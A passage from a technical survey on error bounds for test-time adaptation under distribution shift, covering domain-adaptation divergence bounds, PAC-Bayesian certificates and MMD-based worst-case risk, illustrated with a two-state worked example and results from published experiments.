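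Apart from the factor of 2, this is another integral probability metric. Its functions equal 1 where two classifiers disagree and 0 elsewhere, so measuring it requires no labels.

The joint error λ is the smallest combined error of any single classifier in H:

λ = min [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ].

If h* is the classifier that achieves this minimum, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
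2. By the definition of d, their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most d/2. So ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + d/2.
3. Wherever h and h* disagree on the source, one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Putting these together gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d/2 + λ.

This form is for zero-one loss. Another paper, *Domain Adaptation*, defines a similar distance for arbitrary loss functions.

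In the two-state example, let H contain "always 0", "always 1" and "copy X". "Always 0" and "copy X" disagree when X = 1, which is 20% of the time in the source and 80% in the target. "Always 1" and "copy X" disagree when X = 0, so their disagreement falls from 80% to 20%. "Always 0" and "always 1" disagree on every input in both distributions. The largest change in disagreement is 0.6, which is d/2. "Copy X" has the smallest combined error, 2% in the source plus 2% in the target, so λ is 0.04.

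| Rule | Source error | Limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 21.2% | 85.2% | 78.8% |
| Always 1 | 78.8% | 142.8% | 21.2% |
| Copy X | 2% | 66% | 2% |

The limit for "always 0" is fairly close to its actual error. Total variation gave a slightly smaller limit, 81.2%, but that limit holds only under covariate shift. The new bound allows the labels to change, but using it requires knowing λ.

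### The joint error

The value of 0.04 for λ was calculated from the target's label probabilities, which nobody knows in deployment. Suppose the target inputs keep their source frequencies, so the divergence is zero. If the labels also stay the same, λ is 0.04. If the labels flip, as in the impossibility argument, each rule's source and target errors sum to 100%, so λ is 1. The unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases. The bound still holds after the flip, but only because it exceeds 100% for every rule.

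Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires target labels, and that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier. They leave λ out of their experiments on Amazon reviews, arguing that a classifier which gives positive words high weights and negative words low ones should work for any kind of product. This argument is plausible for reviews, but it still relies on an assumption about target labels.

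The choice of H also affects λ. If H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the divergence is zero for every shift, but λ is 1. Adding "copy X" reduces λ to 0.04 and raises half the divergence to 0.6. A very rich H can make λ small, but half its divergence can then be as large as the total variation, which we can't determine from samples of photographs.

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the average difference between the source and target label probabilities. This term is zero under covariate shift and doesn't depend on H. They state the theorem for any H, but it needs H to contain the labelling function. If H contained only "always 0" and "always 1", for example, the theorem would limit the target error of "always 0" to 21.2%, when the actual error is 78.8%.

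### One divergence for every rule

The bound is much too pessimistic for "copy X", mostly because of the divergence and only slightly because of λ. The divergence adds 0.6 for every rule, even "always 1", which becomes more accurate after the shift.

The second step of the derivation uses only the disagreement between h and h*. "Copy X" is h*, so this disagreement is zero on both distributions. Knowing this would make its limit 6%, but identifying h* requires target labels, so the definition has to cover every pair of hypotheses in H.

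Restricting the pairs to those that include the model in use doesn't help here, because the disagreement between "copy X" and "always 0" still changes by 0.6. This restriction can help when H is a large collection of networks, and Rosenfeld and Garg's critic method uses it.

### Estimating the divergence

Unlike total variation, the divergence can be estimated from samples if H is simple enough. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The three rules have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either label to a single input, but none of them predicts both 1 for X = 0 and 0 for X = 1.

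With VC dimension v and m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the theorem adds a sampling allowance of

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

For the three rules, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.19. The review classifiers use 1,600 words and word pairs and have a VC dimension of 1,601. With the same number of inputs, their allowance is 7.1, or 710 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each distribution.

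To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews. Higher accuracy indicates a larger divergence. But finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable, so a trained one gives only a lower limit on the divergence, and the error bound requires an upper limit.

When the source was book or DVD reviews and the target was clothing reviews, even the lower estimate was well above 1/2, the error rate of guessing. The distances were more useful for comparing sources, since more distant sources led to higher target errors.

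### Aligned features and class proportions

The bound has inspired many methods that train an encoder to make source and target features look alike. This reduces the divergence but can increase λ. Zhao and colleagues show that the joint error rises from 0 to 1 in the two-interval example, where alignment gave the same feature opposite labels.

If the features have the same distribution in the source and the target but the class proportions differ, some error is unavoidable, because a classifier predicts label 1 equally often in both. In the two-state example, label 1 makes up 21.2% of the source and 78.8% of the target. A classifier's error is at least the gap between how often it predicts label 1 and how often that label occurs, so its source and target errors must add up to at least 57.6%.

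The theorem of Zhao and colleagues also covers incomplete alignment. If D_labels is at least D_features, then

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)².

Both terms on the right are Jensen–Shannon distances, which lie between 0 and 1 and compare the source and target each with an even mixture of the two. For fully aligned features in the two-state example, the theorem gives a lower limit of 12.7%, which is weaker than the direct calculation. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) points out that this limit holds for any algorithm.

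The bound also holds when the source and target have different encoders. This version is the most relevant to TTA, since an update changes how the model processes new inputs. Suppose an update turns target input 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input frequencies now match the source, so half the divergence falls from 0.6 to 0. But λ rises from 0.04 to 1, and "copy X" gets 98% of the target wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect in three datasets of handwritten and printed digits with different class proportions. They trained an encoder to produce features that a second network couldn't identify as source or target. In four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, but it could have other causes, such as overtraining.

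### A few target labels

Some TTA papers have adopted this theory. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, let the model request labels for a small number of test inputs. They limit how far its target error can exceed that of the best classifier in H. With the test data treated as a single target, the limit is

w·A + B √( w²/s + (1 − w)²/(1 − s) ).

The share of labelled examples from the source is *s*, and *w* is the weight that training gives to the source. *A* is the divergence plus twice the joint error and an allowance for sampling error, and *B* shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. Without target labels, *w* and *s* are both 1, so the bound is *A* + *B*.

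In the two-state example, leaving out the allowance in A, 10,000 labelled source examples give a limit of 1.33 for δ = 0.05. If 300 of the 10,000 examples come from the target instead, the lowest limit is 0.29, reached at w = 0. At that weight the learner ignores the source, so the size of the shift drops out of the formula and the guarantee depends only on the 300 target labels.

Ben-David and colleagues found a similar switch in their version of this bound. With figures close to those of their review experiments, the bound favours training on the target data alone once there are 3,130 labelled target examples.

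For smaller budgets, where the source still matters, the limit is useful only if the joint error and the VC dimension are both small. Gui and colleagues concede that the VC dimension of their network is far larger than the number of test inputs, but suggest that fine-tuning a trained network is like learning with a much simpler collection of functions. The proof also treats the labelled inputs as random draws from the target, whereas their algorithm, SimATTA, selects inputs with high entropy.

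The labels did improve accuracy. The team adapted a network trained on photographs to paintings, then cartoons, then sketches. On the sketches, SimATTA reached 75.4% accuracy with at most 300 labels. Tent reached 44.7% without labels and 64.4% with labels for 300 randomly chosen images.

### Nearest neighbours from the source

*AdaNPC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the features and labels of the source examples in memory. It classifies a new input by a vote among the input's k nearest neighbours, then stores the input with its predicted label if the prediction is confident enough. It averaged 72.7% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for ordinary training.

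The analysis starts from a similar bound, with the Wasserstein distance in place of the divergence. Restricting the source to examples near the target inputs replaces this distance with a term proportional to

( k / (c·n) )^(1/d),

where n is the number of source examples, d is now the number of features, and c measures how well the source covers the neighbourhood of each target input. Measured shift therefore matters less if the source has enough nearby examples. But the exponent makes progress very slow. With 512 features, increasing n from 1 to 1.28 million, the size of ImageNet, reduces the term by less than 3%. The formula also hides its constants, so it can't produce a numerical limit.

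This bound still contains a joint error, which has to be small. A second bound limits how much the error exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Instead of the joint error, it includes C, the largest difference between the source and target label probabilities at any target input. C is zero under covariate shift, but otherwise using the bound requires assuming that C is small.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a version in which C matters less as more of the neighbours come from the target. This would mean that unlabelled inputs can correct for conditional shift, but the impossibility argument shows that they can't. The stored labels are the model's own predictions, yet the formula has no term for errors in them. If the true labels flipped, most of the stored labels would be wrong, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

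### Matching means and covariances

*Test-time Correlation Alignment* (You, Lu and Huang, 2025) measures the shift by the differences between the means and covariances of the source and target features. It applies a linear map to the target features to reduce these differences. Since the source features are unavailable, it uses the features of the test inputs with the most confident predictions in their place, assuming that the model makes few mistakes on those inputs.

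Their bound adds three main terms: the lowest target error in H, a multiple of the distance between the means and covariances, and twice the joint error. They treat the joint error as constant, so reducing the distance must tighten the bound. But a map that changes the features can also change the joint error, as swapping the two target inputs did.

The bound can also fail because different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Suppose a map subtracts 0.6 from the inputs of the two-state target, so that 0 becomes −0.6 and 1 becomes 0.4. The target's mean and variance now match the source's exactly. A rule that predicts 1 above 0.2 is wrong 2% of the time on both distributions, so the joint error is still 0.04. With plenty of data, the theorem would then imply that any rule with the lowest source error has a target error of at most about 10%. A rule that predicts 1 above 0.5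 has the lowest source error, but it now predicts 0 for the whole target and is wrong 78.8% of the time. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as normally distributed features, for which the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution.

In practice, alignment often helped. In one experiment, accuracy rose steadily as You and colleagues reduced the distance. On CIFAR-10-C, the linear map raised the accuracy of a small image network from 50.8% to 61.0%, although replacing the batch statistics raised it to 73.7%.

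### Applying the bounds during deployment

The original bound requires source inputs to measure the divergence and source labels to measure the error. A developer could release the model with its source error, but that figure becomes outdated when the model adapts, and nobody can recalculate it without labelled source data. You et al. tested adapted networks on CIFAR-10 images from the source distribution. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.3% after adaptation with Tent, and to 63.1% with a method that trains on pseudo-labels.

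In principle, the bound can handle a model that changes after every batch, because it holds for every classifier in H. But H must contain every model that the updates could produce, and for a neural network, such an H usually has a very large VC dimension. Small batches are a problem even when H is simple. For the three rules, with 64 inputs from each distribution, the sampling allowance alone is 1.83, which makes the limit vacuous.

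Like the sampling radius for MMD, the allowance assumes independent draws from one fixed target, which a video stream doesn't provide. Gui and colleagues extend their bound to future targets by assuming each is close to some distribution the model has already been exposed to. Nobody can check this for a new target until its inputs arrive, and even then nobody can tell from the inputs whether the joint error is small.

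## PAC-Bayesian bounds and their tightness on neural networks

A bound based on VC dimension adds the same allowance for every classifier in H. For a neural network, H contains an enormous number of classifiers that no update would produce. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, make the allowance depend on how far a predictor has moved from a starting point chosen in advance. If an adapted network stays close to the released one, its allowance could be much smaller.

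### Prior, posterior and the KL charge

PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a distribution over predictors. The learner fixes one distribution, the prior π, before seeing the labelled examples used in the bound, and may choose another, the posterior ρ, after seeing them. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the learner doesn't have to use Bayes' rule, and the bound holds even if the prior was a bad guess.

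A randomised predictor classifies an input by drawing a rule from ρ and returning that rule's answer. Its error rate is the average error of the rules, weighted by ρ. In the two-state example, a posterior with equal weight on "always 0" and "copy X" has a source error of (21.2% + 2%)/2 = 11.6%.

The penalty for moving from the prior π to the posterior ρ is KL(ρ‖π), the KL divergence between these two distributions over predictors. With a uniform prior over the three rules, a posterior that always uses one rule has a KL divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and one that uses two rules equally often has a KL divergence of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

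García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from the following form of the bound. With n labelled examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(observed error ‖ true error) ≤ K, where K = ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Both error rates belong to the randomised predictor. The lower-case kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

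kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

There are two common ways to turn this into a limit on the true error. The square-root form uses the inequality kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², which gives

true error ≤ observed error + √(K/2).

The inverse-kl form is tighter. A computer searches for the largest q that satisfies kl(p‖q) ≤ K, where p is the observed error. With δ = 0.05 and an observed error of 2%, the two forms give:

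| | One of three rules | Illustrative network |
|---|---|---|
| KL(ρ‖π) | 1.10 | 5,000 |
| Labelled examples | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| √(K/2) | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| Square-root limit | 4.2% | 24.4% |
| Inverse-kl limit | 2.7% | 15.1% |

The inverse form tightens the limit most when the observed error is close to zero. For "always 0", which has an observed error of 21.2%, it lowers the limit only from 23.4% to 23.0%.

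For only three rules, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each, with a third of δ for each, is simpler than using the square-root form and slightly tighter, adding 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.2. But this method fails for infinitely many predictors, whereas the KL term can stay finite.

### One event for every posterior

The proof shows why the learner may choose the posterior late:

1. Take one rule and a random sample of at least eight examples. The quantity exp(n · kl(observed error ‖ true error)) is at most 2√n on average over samples.
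2. The same is true after averaging over the prior, because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, this prior average is therefore at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any function f of the rule, the average of f under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under π. Setting f to n · kl gives the bound, because the kl between two average error rates is no larger than the average kl.

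The inequality in the last step is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) describes as a common ancestor of PAC-Bayesian theory and modern information-theoretic analysis. Only the second step is probabilistic, and it doesn't involve ρ. The bound therefore holds for all posteriors at once, so the learner can search for the one with the lowest bound.

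PAC-Bayesian bounds suit adaptation because, as Ariq and colleagues point out, the posterior may depend on unlabelled target data as well as the source examples. A TTA method could update a network after every batch and recompute the bound each time from the same labelled source examples, without increasing the failure probability δ.

The bound still limits only the source error. For "always 0" the limit is 23%, while the target error is 78.8%. An ordinary held-out test can also bound the source error more simply. If an update uses only target inputs, it is independent of any labelled source examples that the developer has set aside. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the updated model without a KL term, and with 10,000 examples it adds 1.2 points to the measured error, however far the weights have moved. A prior centred on the released network also requires set-aside examples, because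 the examples used in the bound must not have influenced the prior. The PAC-Bayesian bound is more useful when the same examples also guide the choice of update, or when there are too few to set aside.

### Adding noise to a network

A network's weights can take a continuous range of values, and a continuous prior gives any exact setting a probability of zero. A posterior that always uses one adapted network therefore has an infinite KL. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the prior on a finite set of update steps, but the usual solution is to add random noise to the weights. If prior and posterior are normal distributions centred on w₀ and w, with standard deviation σ for every weight, then

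KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

Suppose an update changes each of a million weights by 0.003, so that the distance ‖w − w₀‖ is 3. With σ = 0.03 the KL is 5,000, as in the table, and with σ = 0.003 it is 500,000. More noise reduces the KL, but the noisy networks may then make more mistakes. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization* reports that for networks with a million or more parameters, the noise must stay very small, which makes the certificates highly conservative or vacuous. In principle, only the parameters that an update changes need noise, which favours methods like Tent that leave most weights unchanged.

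Hospitals and car makers would usually deploy one network rather than draw a random one for every image, so they also need to extend the limit to that network. Ariq and colleagues give two standard ways to do this. One is to deploy the majority vote, which picks the label with the most weight under ρ. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the posterior is wrong too, so the vote's error is at most twice that of the randomised predictor, and a limit of 15% becomes 30%.

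The other way works for any single network. Its error is at most the randomised predictor's error plus the rate at which the network disagrees with random draws from ρ. Measuring this rate requires only fresh, unlabelled target inputs. If the network and the draws disagree on 300 of 10,000 inputs, a 15% limit on the randomised predictor's target error becomes a limit of 15% + 3% + 1.2% = 19.2% for the network, with the 1.2% allowing for sampling error. If the limits on the randomised predictor's error and the disagreement rate each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is up to 10%.

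### Adding the shift

To get from source error to target error, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, split the error of a randomised predictor into two parts. Draw two rules independently from ρ. Let d be the probability that they disagree and e the probability that both are wrong. With two possible labels, exactly one rule is wrong whenever they disagree, so

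error = d/2 + e.

Anyone can measure d from unlabelled inputs, but measuring e requires labels. For an equal mixture of "always 0" and "copy X", the values are:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, d | 10% | 40% |
| Joint error, e | 6.6% | 20.4% |
| Error, d/2 + e | 11.6% | 40.4% |

(The joint error here is the rate at which two draws are both wrong, unlike λ in the previous section, which is the combined error of the best classifier.) Subtracting the source error from the target error gives the additive bound:

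target error ≤ source error + ½|d_T − d_S| + |e_T − e_S|.

In the example this is 11.6% + 15% + 13.8% = 40.4%, which equals the actual error. But calculating the 13.8% requires target labels. In practice, Germain and colleagues assume this term is small and neglect it. Neglecting it here would give 26.6%, well below the actual error.

Their original additive bound, from 2013, is looser. It adds two terms to the source error: the whole difference in disagreement, and a label term that includes the error of the best target posterior and how often ρ disagrees with it on each distribution. For the same mixture it gives 11.6% + 30% + 52% = 93.6%. Unlike the newer version, it can exceed the source error even when the source and target are identical.

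Both versions work poorly when the posterior is concentrated on a single rule. A single rule leaves no disagreement to measure, so the newer version guarantees only that target error is at most source error plus the difference between them. Adding a little noise to a trained network causes nearly the same problem, because the noisy copies seldom disagree.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, derive a multiplicative bound that measures the disagreement directly on the target. In its simplest form it is

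target error ≤ d_T/2 + β · e_S + η.

Here β is the largest ratio of target probability to source probability for any input-label pair that occurs in the source. The term η covers the pairs that occur only in the target and is at most their total probability. For the mixture above, β is 4 and η is 0, so the limit is 20% + 4 × 6.6% = 46.4%.

Under covariate shift with overlap, β is the maximum importance weight W, and this bound never exceeds W times the source error. It is lower than that when the rules disagree mainly on inputs that become rarer. For an equal mixture of "always 1" and "copy X", the bound is 86.6%, while multiplying the source error by W = 4 gives 161.6%. The mixture's actual target error is 11.6%.

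If labels can change, the inputs no longer determine β. When the labels flip but the inputs stay the same, β is 0.98/0.02 = 49, and the limit for "copy X" correctly rises to 98%.

| Term | Bound | Computable without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Additive | Yes |
| Change in disagreement | Additive | Yes |
| Label term | Additive | No |
| Target disagreement | Multiplicative | Yes |
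| Source joint error | Multiplicative | Yes |
| Largest ratio, β | Multiplicative | Only under covariate shift, with a good estimate of the weights |
| Target-only cases, η | Multiplicative | No, but zero if overlap holds |

The "yes" entries become upper bounds only with an added KL penalty for sampling error. This penalty is especially large in the multiplicative bound. Disagreement and joint error depend on pairs of rules, which doubles the KL divergence, and β also multiplies the penalty for joint error.

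### Tests on digits and chest X-rays

Researchers have mostly used such bounds to design training methods, without computing the bounds themselves. Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 domain adaptation bounds, none of which had been computed in full in the paper that introduced it. Most contained a term that requires either target labels or an intractable maximization over all networks.

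They tested four PAC-Bayesian bounds: the additive and multiplicative bounds of Germain and colleagues, one based on MMD, and one based on importance weighting. The last is

target error ≤ (weighted source error)/γ + β · ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ(1 − γ)m ),

where m is the number of labelled source examples and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two terms. It gives each source error its own weight, while the multiplicative bound multiplies the whole joint error by the largest weight.

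They built two tasks that were meant to satisfy covariate shift and overlap:

- **Digits.** MNIST contains plain handwritten digits, and MNIST-M has the same kind of digits blended with patches of photographs. In the source, 1/12 of the zeros came from MNIST-M, and this share rose by 1/12 with each digit. The remaining images formed the target. The networks had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9.
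- **Chest X-rays.** The source combined the CheXpert collection with 20% of another, ChestX-ray14, for 246,072 images in total. The other 89,696 images from ChestX-ray14 formed the target. The networks had to recognise images labelled "No Finding", which in most runs were only 32 pixels wide.

In both tasks, β was about 11. Breitholtz and Johansson assumed the importance weights were exactly right, and they used target labels to calculate the label term in the additive bound. They trained LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a fully connected network and ResNet-50.

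With ordinary priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. The KL term was a large part of the reason, and β made it larger. With a KL of 5,000, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this term in the importance-weighting formula is at least 0.20 without a shift and 2.2 with β = 11, whatever the value of γ. With β = 11, the bound is therefore vacuous even if the network makes no mistakes on the source.

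### Priors learned from data

Breitholtz and Johansson then used part of the labelled source data to choose a better prior:

1. They set aside a fraction of the source examples, 30% in several experiments, and trained the network on them for one pass. The resulting weights became the centre of the prior.
2. They continued training on all the source data for up to five more passes. The new weights became the centre of the posterior.
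3. They computed the bound using only the examples that had not influenced the prior.

This is valid because the prior remains independent of the examples in the bound. It reduces the KL because the posterior starts at the prior's centre, not at random weights. For LeNet-5, some of the bounds fell below 100% on both tasks. The additive bound was the tightest overall, but it needs target labels. The importance-weighting bound was almost as tight, and was the tightest that used no target labels. The multiplicative bound was generally looser than both. The largest part of the MMD bound was initially the distance between source and target images, which training the network could not reduce.

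Reserving more data for the prior tightened the bound only up to a point, since it left fewer examples for computing the bound. Training longer also increased the KL divergence. The bounds were usually lowest before the network reached its best target accuracy, so a developer who stopped training at the lowest bound would usually have chosen a network with lower target accuracy.

García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on harder tasks, such as CIFAR-10, using a data-dependent prior amounts to an ordinary split between training and test data. In earlier work they cite, the posterior hardly moved from the prior and was no more accurate than it. Nearly all the learning had happened while choosing the prior, and the remaining examples served as a test set. The bound can still be valid and tight in such cases, but the PAC-Bayesian part adds little beyond a held-out test. This partly fits the results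 of Breitholtz and Johansson, who attribute the tightness of their importance-weighting bound to a point in training where the KL divergence between posterior and prior was very small.

The experiments were also easier than deployment. The networks did not adapt to the target, and the weights were known because the shift was artificial. Each reported bound used an average over only five pairs of sampled networks, so it approximates the exact bound.

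### Results from 2025 and 2026

García-Pérez and colleagues improved the bound without using data to choose the prior. They trained networks to minimise the error limit itself, using the exact gradient of the inverse-kl form or a close approximation to the limit:

true error ≤ p + K + √(2pK),

where p is the observed error. For the three-rule example, with p = 2%, this gives 2.7%, the same as the inverse form after rounding. For the illustrative network it gives 18.3%, between the inverse-kl and square-root limits. They report the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, in experiments with priors that didn't depend on the data. To estimate the error of the randomised predictor, they sampled 150,000 networks from the posterior. These bounds assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so they deal with the KL charge but not with the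 shift.

In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) tested importance-weighted certificates on real shifts in tabular data. They trained a neural network to estimate the weights, constraining them to average 1 on the source data. One task used bank marketing records from different periods, and the other five used census income data from one US state to make predictions about another. The median upper bound on error was 29.8%, well below the 50% error of guessing.

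They then used target labels to check how often the limit was actually above the target error, a frequency known as coverage. Each row below shows how coverage varied with the change in the share of positive labels:

| Change in the share of positive labels | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None (three tasks) | 100% |
| 6 percentage points | 40% |
| 14 percentage points | 30% |
| 42 percentage points | 0% |

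Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to label shift, which their covariate shift assumption excludes. That is plausible, but a change in class shares doesn't prove it. In the two-state example, the share of label 1 rises by 57.6 points under pure covariate shift, and correct weights would account for the whole change. Poorly estimated weights could also cause failures, because the certificate bounds the reweighted source error, not the target error directly. With only six tasks, the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, a user without target labels would have seen a reasonable-looking bound and had no warning that it was wrong.

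Their "anytime" version holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above a minimum, so a user can keep checking it as data arrive. It is slightly looser, which raised coverage from the ordinary version's 30% to 76.7% on the California-to-South Dakota task. On the bank data, coverage was still only 2.5%. The extra looseness accounts for repeated checking, so it can't reliably compensate for wrong weights or changed labels.

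Recent work also uses PAC-Bayesian bounds in control and forecasting. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to account for distribution shift, but its algorithm is for linear control systems. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is closer to TTA because it recalibrates a deployed forecasting model, using a certificate as a penalty. Such a penalty can discourage large updates, but it limits the target error only if the assumptions about the shift hold.

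Ariq and colleagues describe complete, non-vacuous certification of unrestricted test-time adaptation as an open problem for image networks. Their own certificate for Tent was vacuous, and a smaller KL term would not have fixed it. Their theorem requires label frequencies to be stable within each feature cluster and the network to give every image in a cluster the same prediction, but the adapted networks did not meet the second requirement.

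## Worst-case error over all distributions within a given distance

PAC-Bayesian bounds limit the source error, but most of them need a separate shift term that cannot be computed without target labels. Worst-case bounds replace this term with a distance and limit the highest error under any distribution within that distance of the source.

### Ambiguity sets

An ambiguity set contains all the distributions that someone treats as possible. It is usually a ball, made up of every distribution Q whose distance from the source P is at most some radius ε:

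U = { Q : d(Q, P) ≤ ε }.

A model's worst-case risk is its highest risk under any distribution in this set. Using it as a certificate requires showing that the set contains the target distribution with high probability, then calculating the worst-case risk or an upper bound on it. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, set out these two steps for a simpler problem, where the set is centered on a training sample and must contain the distribution the sample came from.

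The worst-case risk is also the lowest upper bound on target error that a distance alone can justify. If a user knows the source distribution exactly, but knows only that the target lies within ε of it, the target could be the distribution within that distance that has the highest error.

In the two-state example, the MMD between source and target is 0.849. The ball of this radius around the source contains every input distribution in which X = 1 has a probability between 0 and 0.8. If the label probabilities for each value of X stay the same, the worst-case error of "always 0" is 78.8%, which is also its actual target error. "Copy X" has an error of 2% throughout the ball. "Always 1" has a worst-case error of 98%, which occurs when X is always 0 in the target. Its actual target error is 21.2%, but any valid upper bound based only on this distance must be at least 98%.

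### The MMD bound

With two possible inputs, one can check the whole ball by hand. For larger problems, Ariq proposed a bound in *MMD-Balls as Credal Sets* that needs only the distance and one number describing the loss. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let f(x) be the conditional loss, the model's expected loss at input x under the source's label probabilities. Under covariate shift, the source risk is the average of f over source inputs, and the target risk is its average over target inputs.
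2. If f belongs to the kernel's function space, f(x) is the inner product of f and the feature vector φ(x). The average of f is then the inner product of f and the average feature vector, so the target risk minus the source risk is ⟨f, μ_T − μ_S⟩, where μ_T and μ_S are the two average feature vectors.
3. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The length of μ_T − μ_S is the MMD, so if the norm of f is at most L, the difference between the risks is at most L × MMD.
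4. A PAC-Bayesian upper limit replaces the unknown source risk.

This gives

target risk ≤ PAC-Bayesian limit on source risk + L × MMD.

Adding a constant to f changes both averages equally, so their difference stays the same. One can therefore centre f, meaning subtract a constant c from it, before measuring its norm. Ariq and colleagues do this in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, the later revision of Ariq's paper, and also allow for an imperfect fit and for changed labels. If f differs from a centred function of norm L by at most a at every input, the bound grows by 2a. If the label probabilities change by at most η on average, the bound grows by η.

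For the two-state example, take the kernel that is 1 for equal inputs and 0 for unequal ones. The norm of f is then √(f(0)² + f(1)²). "Always 0" has conditional losses of 0.02 and 0.98, so its norm is 0.980. Subtracting 0.5 from both leaves −0.48 and 0.48, with a norm of 0.679. Ignoring sampling error, the limits are:

| Rule | Limit without centring | Limit with centring | Worst case in the ball | Actual target error |
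|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 104.4% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Always 1 | 162.0% | 136.4% | 98% | 21.2% |
| Copy X | 4.4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

With centring, the bound is exact for "copy X" and "always 0". "Copy X" has the same loss at both inputs, so its centred norm is 0 and no shift in the inputs can raise its bound. For "always 0", the shift happens to go in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For "always 1", the same shift lowers the error by 57.6 points, but the bound adds 57.6 points because the MMD measures the size of the shift but not its direction.

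The limit for "always 1" exceeds the worst case in the ball. Staib and Jegelka explain that such slack arises because the bound allows any vector of the right length as the difference between the average features, including vectors that would require negative probabilities. A limit of 136.4% corresponds to giving X = 1 a probability of −0.4.

Sampling error raises these figures. With 10,000 labelled source examples and 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the PAC-Bayesian allowance and the sampling radius for MMD raise the limit for "always 0" to 86%. With a target batch of 64, the limit would be about 117%.

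### Credal sets and a rule for adapting

The "credal sets" in Ariq's title come from the theory of imprecise probability, associated with the philosopher and statistician Peter Walley. A credal set is a collection of distributions that represents a person's uncertainty when the evidence doesn't identify a single distribution. Every model then has a lower risk and an upper risk, which are its smallest and largest risks over the distributions in the set. In the two-state ball, these are 2% and 78.8% for "always 0", 21.2% and 98% for "always 1", and both 2% for "copy X".

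Ariq uses this to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right distribution, and a wide interval between the lower and upper risk represents it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the distribution is known, such as the 2% of flipped labels. "Copy X" has only aleatoric uncertainty here, but this holds only if the label probabilities are fixed. If they can change by η on average, with η up to 0.96, the upper risk of "copy X" is 2% + η.

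The original paper also proposes deciding when to adapt by comparing the upper risk with r_max, the highest risk that the user will tolerate. This rule can serve as a safety limit, but it doesn't compare two models. Suppose r_max is 20%, the current model has an error of 2%, and an updated model has an upper risk of 10%. The update passes, even though it could raise the error fivefold. With r_max at 25%, "always 1" fails by a wide margin, although replacing "always 0" with it would cut the target error from 78.8% to 21.2%. A high upper risk for the current model also doesn't show that an update would lower the error.

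The revision therefore drops the broader reading. An upper risk below a tolerance chosen in advance supports using a model on distributions in the stated set, but choosing between two models requires a bound on the difference between their risks.

### Where the norm comes from

The bound's usefulness depends on L, which depends on the conditional loss at every possible input, including inputs the developer has never seen. The conditional loss depends on the label probabilities, so knowing all the network's weights isn't enough to determine it.

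A smooth loss function is not enough. Ariq and colleagues give a counterexample with one feature, z, between 0 and 1. The label is 0 when z is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is

loss(z, y) = ( ln(1 + e^z) − yz ) / 2.

This loss is half the cross-entropy of a model whose raw score for label 1 is z. For each label, it is smooth in z and stays between 0 and 1. But the label changes at z = 1/2, so the conditional loss is discontinuous there, dropping by 1/4 from 0.487 to 0.237. The function space of the kernel exp(−α|z − z′|) contains only continuous functions, so this conditional loss has no finite norm.

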